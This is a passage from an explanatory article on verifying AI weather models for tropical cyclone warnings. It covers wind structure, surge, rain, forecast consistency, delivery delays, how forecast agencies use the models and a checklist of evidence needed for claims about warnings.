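A forecast that puts the strongest winds at the wrong distance from the storm's centre could mislead a town even if the track and the maximum wind were perfect. If the strongest winds blow 30 km from the centre but the model puts them at 60 km, a town 30 km from the track gets stronger winds than forecast, and one 60 km away gets weaker winds.

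Weng and Gori also tested gradient wind balance, the relation between the wind around a low and the slope of its pressure. The AI storms satisfied it less often than ERA5's did, particularly near the centre. In a hypothetical storm at about 20 degrees north, with a wind of 50 m/s (97 knots) at 50 km from the centre, the pressure has to rise by about 0.6 hPa per kilometre to balance that wind. If the model's pressure rises by only 0.4 hPa per kilometre, the slope supports a wind of just 40 m/s (79 knots). Two people estimating damage from the same forecast, one using its wind and the other its pressure, would then assume storms of different strength.

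The study compares Aurora with ERA5, which makes tropical cyclones too weak, so agreement between them doesn't show that Aurora's intensities are right. Many of the results also come from comparing whole collections of storms, and a model could produce the right mix of strong and weak storms but still be wrong about which storm will be strong. The findings may not apply to newer ensembles such as WeatherNext Cyclones. According to Gori, forecasters can adjust for a model that always underestimates intensity, but only if they know about the bias.

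### Surge and rain

Storm surge depends on much more than a storm's central pressure. The hurricane center's surge model, P-Surge, simulates many versions of each storm, varying the landfall location, forward speed, strength and size by amounts that reflect past errors in the official forecast. The center uses these simulations to map the flood level that the surge has a 10% chance of exceeding at each place.

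Better tracks from an AI model could narrow the range of landfall locations, but they would not reduce the uncertainty in the storm's strength or size. P-Surge would also need the AI model's own past errors in track, strength and size. A fair test would run the surge model with and without the AI forecast and compare both results with water levels measured on the coast.

Rain can cause deadly floods far inland and well outside the cone. Japanese researchers write in the Typhoon Committee's report that AI models place rain fairly well but forecast too little of it. Ho and colleagues found that some AI models matched or beat the IFS on daily rainfall over Hong Kong, especially for heavier rain. Both findings can be true, because the IFS may also underestimate heavy rain and Hong Kong is one small area. Track and pressure scores can't replace checking rain forecasts against gauges.

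### Forecasts that keep changing

Average errors also don't show jumps between successive forecasts, like those in Google DeepMind's tracks for Hurricane Lowell. *AICON* (2026), which describes the German weather service's AI model, measures these jumps with a flip-flop index. The index adds up the differences between successive forecasts, counting only the cases where the newer forecast is further from the target.

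Suppose the wind at a port will reach 60 knots, and two models each forecast it five times:

| | Successive forecasts | Mean error | Flip-flop index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpy model | 40, 50, 45, 55, 50 knots | 12 knots | 10 knots |
| Steady model | 40, 45, 50, 50, 55 knots | 12 knots | 0 |

The steady model is easier to plan with.

Cangialosi and colleagues compared how consistent four- and five-day Atlantic track forecasts were in 2023–2025. The official forecasts changed less from one to the next than those of GFS, ECMWF's physics-based model and the weighted combination HCCA, and also had smaller errors. Local 10 reports that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. AI models aren't always jumpy. In the Hong Kong Observatory's first year of using AI models for its forecasts, their successive runs were more consistent than those of the physics-based models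 it compared them with.

### Delivery, and places with few observations

AI models take only minutes to run, but their output can still arrive late, as some of it did at the hurricane center in 2025. A test on past storms misses this problem if it assumes every forecast arrived on time. If a model's output comes six hours late, a town that would have had 36 hours of warning gets 30.

Good scores near the United States may not carry over to other coasts. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the National Hurricane Center's track errors for 2021–2025 were smaller at every lead time when US coastal watches or warnings were in effect. They credit the extra observations, such as those from aircraft sent into threatening storms. Those flights probably improve the models' starting states too. A country without such flights may get worse forecasts from the same model and will have a less certain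 best track to check them against.

Malaysia's weather service found AI tracks promising for cyclones near the equator, but it compared them only visually. It wants a more thorough check that includes weak, unnamed storms. Most published tests leave these storms out, although they can still do damage there.

### How warning services use AI models

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, supports the use of AI models, but its member countries agreed at its October 2025 congress that AI must complement existing forecasting methods and not replace them. WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025) also reports their view that AI still has considerable difficulty forecasting local high-impact weather, and that developers have to address this and test the models before operational use.

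WMO's current guidance, in *Artificial intelligence*, is that AI models must be rigorously verified before operational use, and that they may do worse during rare events and where observations are sparse. Human experts remain responsible for judging the output and turning it into action, and national weather services remain the authoritative source of public warnings. In a pilot project in Malawi, forecasters use a Norwegian model to produce their own AI forecasts, compare these with their existing forecasts and assess whether the AI forecasts are useful for early warnings.

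Asian services use AI models mainly for tracks and add other methods for strength. The Typhoon Committee's report gives several examples:

- Since 2025, the Hong Kong Observatory has combined several AI models with physics-based ones in its track forecasts. For intensity, it feeds an AI model's large-scale forecast into a physics-based regional model with a finer grid. In case studies, this method captured the rapid intensification of Typhoon Yagi well.
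- China's National Meteorological Center corrects AI intensity forecasts with a neural network. This removes the average bias and reduces the mean absolute error by 40%.
- South Korea's service runs three AI models from three different starting analyses, and forecasters see all nine results beside the physics-based forecasts.

The report also compares 19 sets of AI forecasts for the western North Pacific in 2024. The best AI models had smaller track errors than the official and physics-based forecasts, and their advantage grew with lead time. But their winds were too weak, often with more than twice the bias of the official and physics-based forecasts. By five days ahead, typhoons moved too fast on average in all 19 sets, which would make the forecast arrival too early. One storm, Shanshan, strongly influenced the errors at long lead times, so this may not be a lasting bias.

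Scores sometimes differed substantially between agencies that ran the same AI model from the same starting data. The report suggests that differences in how the agencies prepared the input and tracked the storms may explain this. A service therefore can't assume that a model's published score applies to its own installation.

The US hurricane center tests AI models before using them. In his interview with the National Weather Service, Hogsett explains that AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors, so comparing them helps forecasters judge the range of possible outcomes.

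### More notice, and the risk of relying on AI alone

AI models could give people more time to prepare. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking*, officials say forecasters could notify people five days ahead instead of three if Google DeepMind's model keeps performing well.

The cone gives a rough idea of how much improvement this would take. For a five-day track forecast to be as accurate as today's three-day forecast, its circle would have to shrink by 52% in the Atlantic and 43% in the eastern and central Pacific. In early results for 2026, the model's five-day track error was up to 30% smaller than the official one. Shrinking the five-day circle by 30% would make it about the size of today's four-day circle in both regions. The evidence so far therefore supports roughly one extra day of notice about the track, but it comes mostly from the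 Pacific.

An extra day of warning can be valuable when an evacuation is slow. At the 2025 congress, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 24 hours' notice of a dangerous event can reduce damage by up to 30%. That figure is for one day's notice compared with none, and a fifth day probably adds much less than the first. AI models may help most in countries that can't afford to run a large physics-based model.

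There is also a strong case against relying on AI models alone. Several AI models may agree because they learned from the same data, usually ERA5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Japanese researchers averaged the track forecasts of three AI models for all western North Pacific cyclones from 2021 to 2024. Adding four physics-based models made the average more accurate, even though individual AI models often forecast tracks better than individual physics-based ones.

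The evidence on difficult tracks is mixed. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that physics-based models did better on storms that turned abruptly. For Typhoon Khanun, Pangu-Weather produced the storm's low pressure but not its strong vertical winds. In a Japanese test on typhoons from 2021 to 2023, however, Pangu-Weather stayed accurate on unusual tracks, but it did not fix the cases where many physics-based models went badly wrong. A service that used only one kind of model would have no independent forecast to help it detect such a failure.

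AI models can also underestimate storms stronger than any in their training data, with no sign that anything is wrong, as FourCastNet did in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. For now, AI models are safest when used alongside physics-based models, with experienced forecasters deciding what to warn about. Raw winds from an AI model shouldn't trigger or cancel a warning automatically.

### A checklist for claims about warnings

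| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model forecasts tracks well three days ahead | Track errors against best tracks, on the same forecasts for every model, with the share of storms each model lost |
| It forecasts dangerous wind at a port | Hits, misses and false alarms at the port's own threshold, including storms that missed the port |
| A site can act on its probabilities | Calibration near the probability at which the site would act, such as 10% |
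| It forecasts when preparations must end | Errors in the start of 34-knot winds, and how often they began before the earliest reasonable time |
| It can warn of storms that have not formed | Forecasts for every day of a season, including days when nothing formed |
| It improves surge or flood warnings | Surge or rain forecasts made with and without the model, checked against tide or rain gauges |
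| It gives an extra day of notice | Equally accurate and calibrated forecasts a day earlier, with a record of run-to-run changes and delivery times |
| It works in a particular country | Recent storms from that region, run on the local service's own system with the observations available there |
| It works on record-breaking storms | Tests on storms stronger than any in its training data, with false alarms counted |
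| It can replace physics-based models | Live results over several seasons in which adding physics-based models no longer improves the forecast, including on the worst cases |
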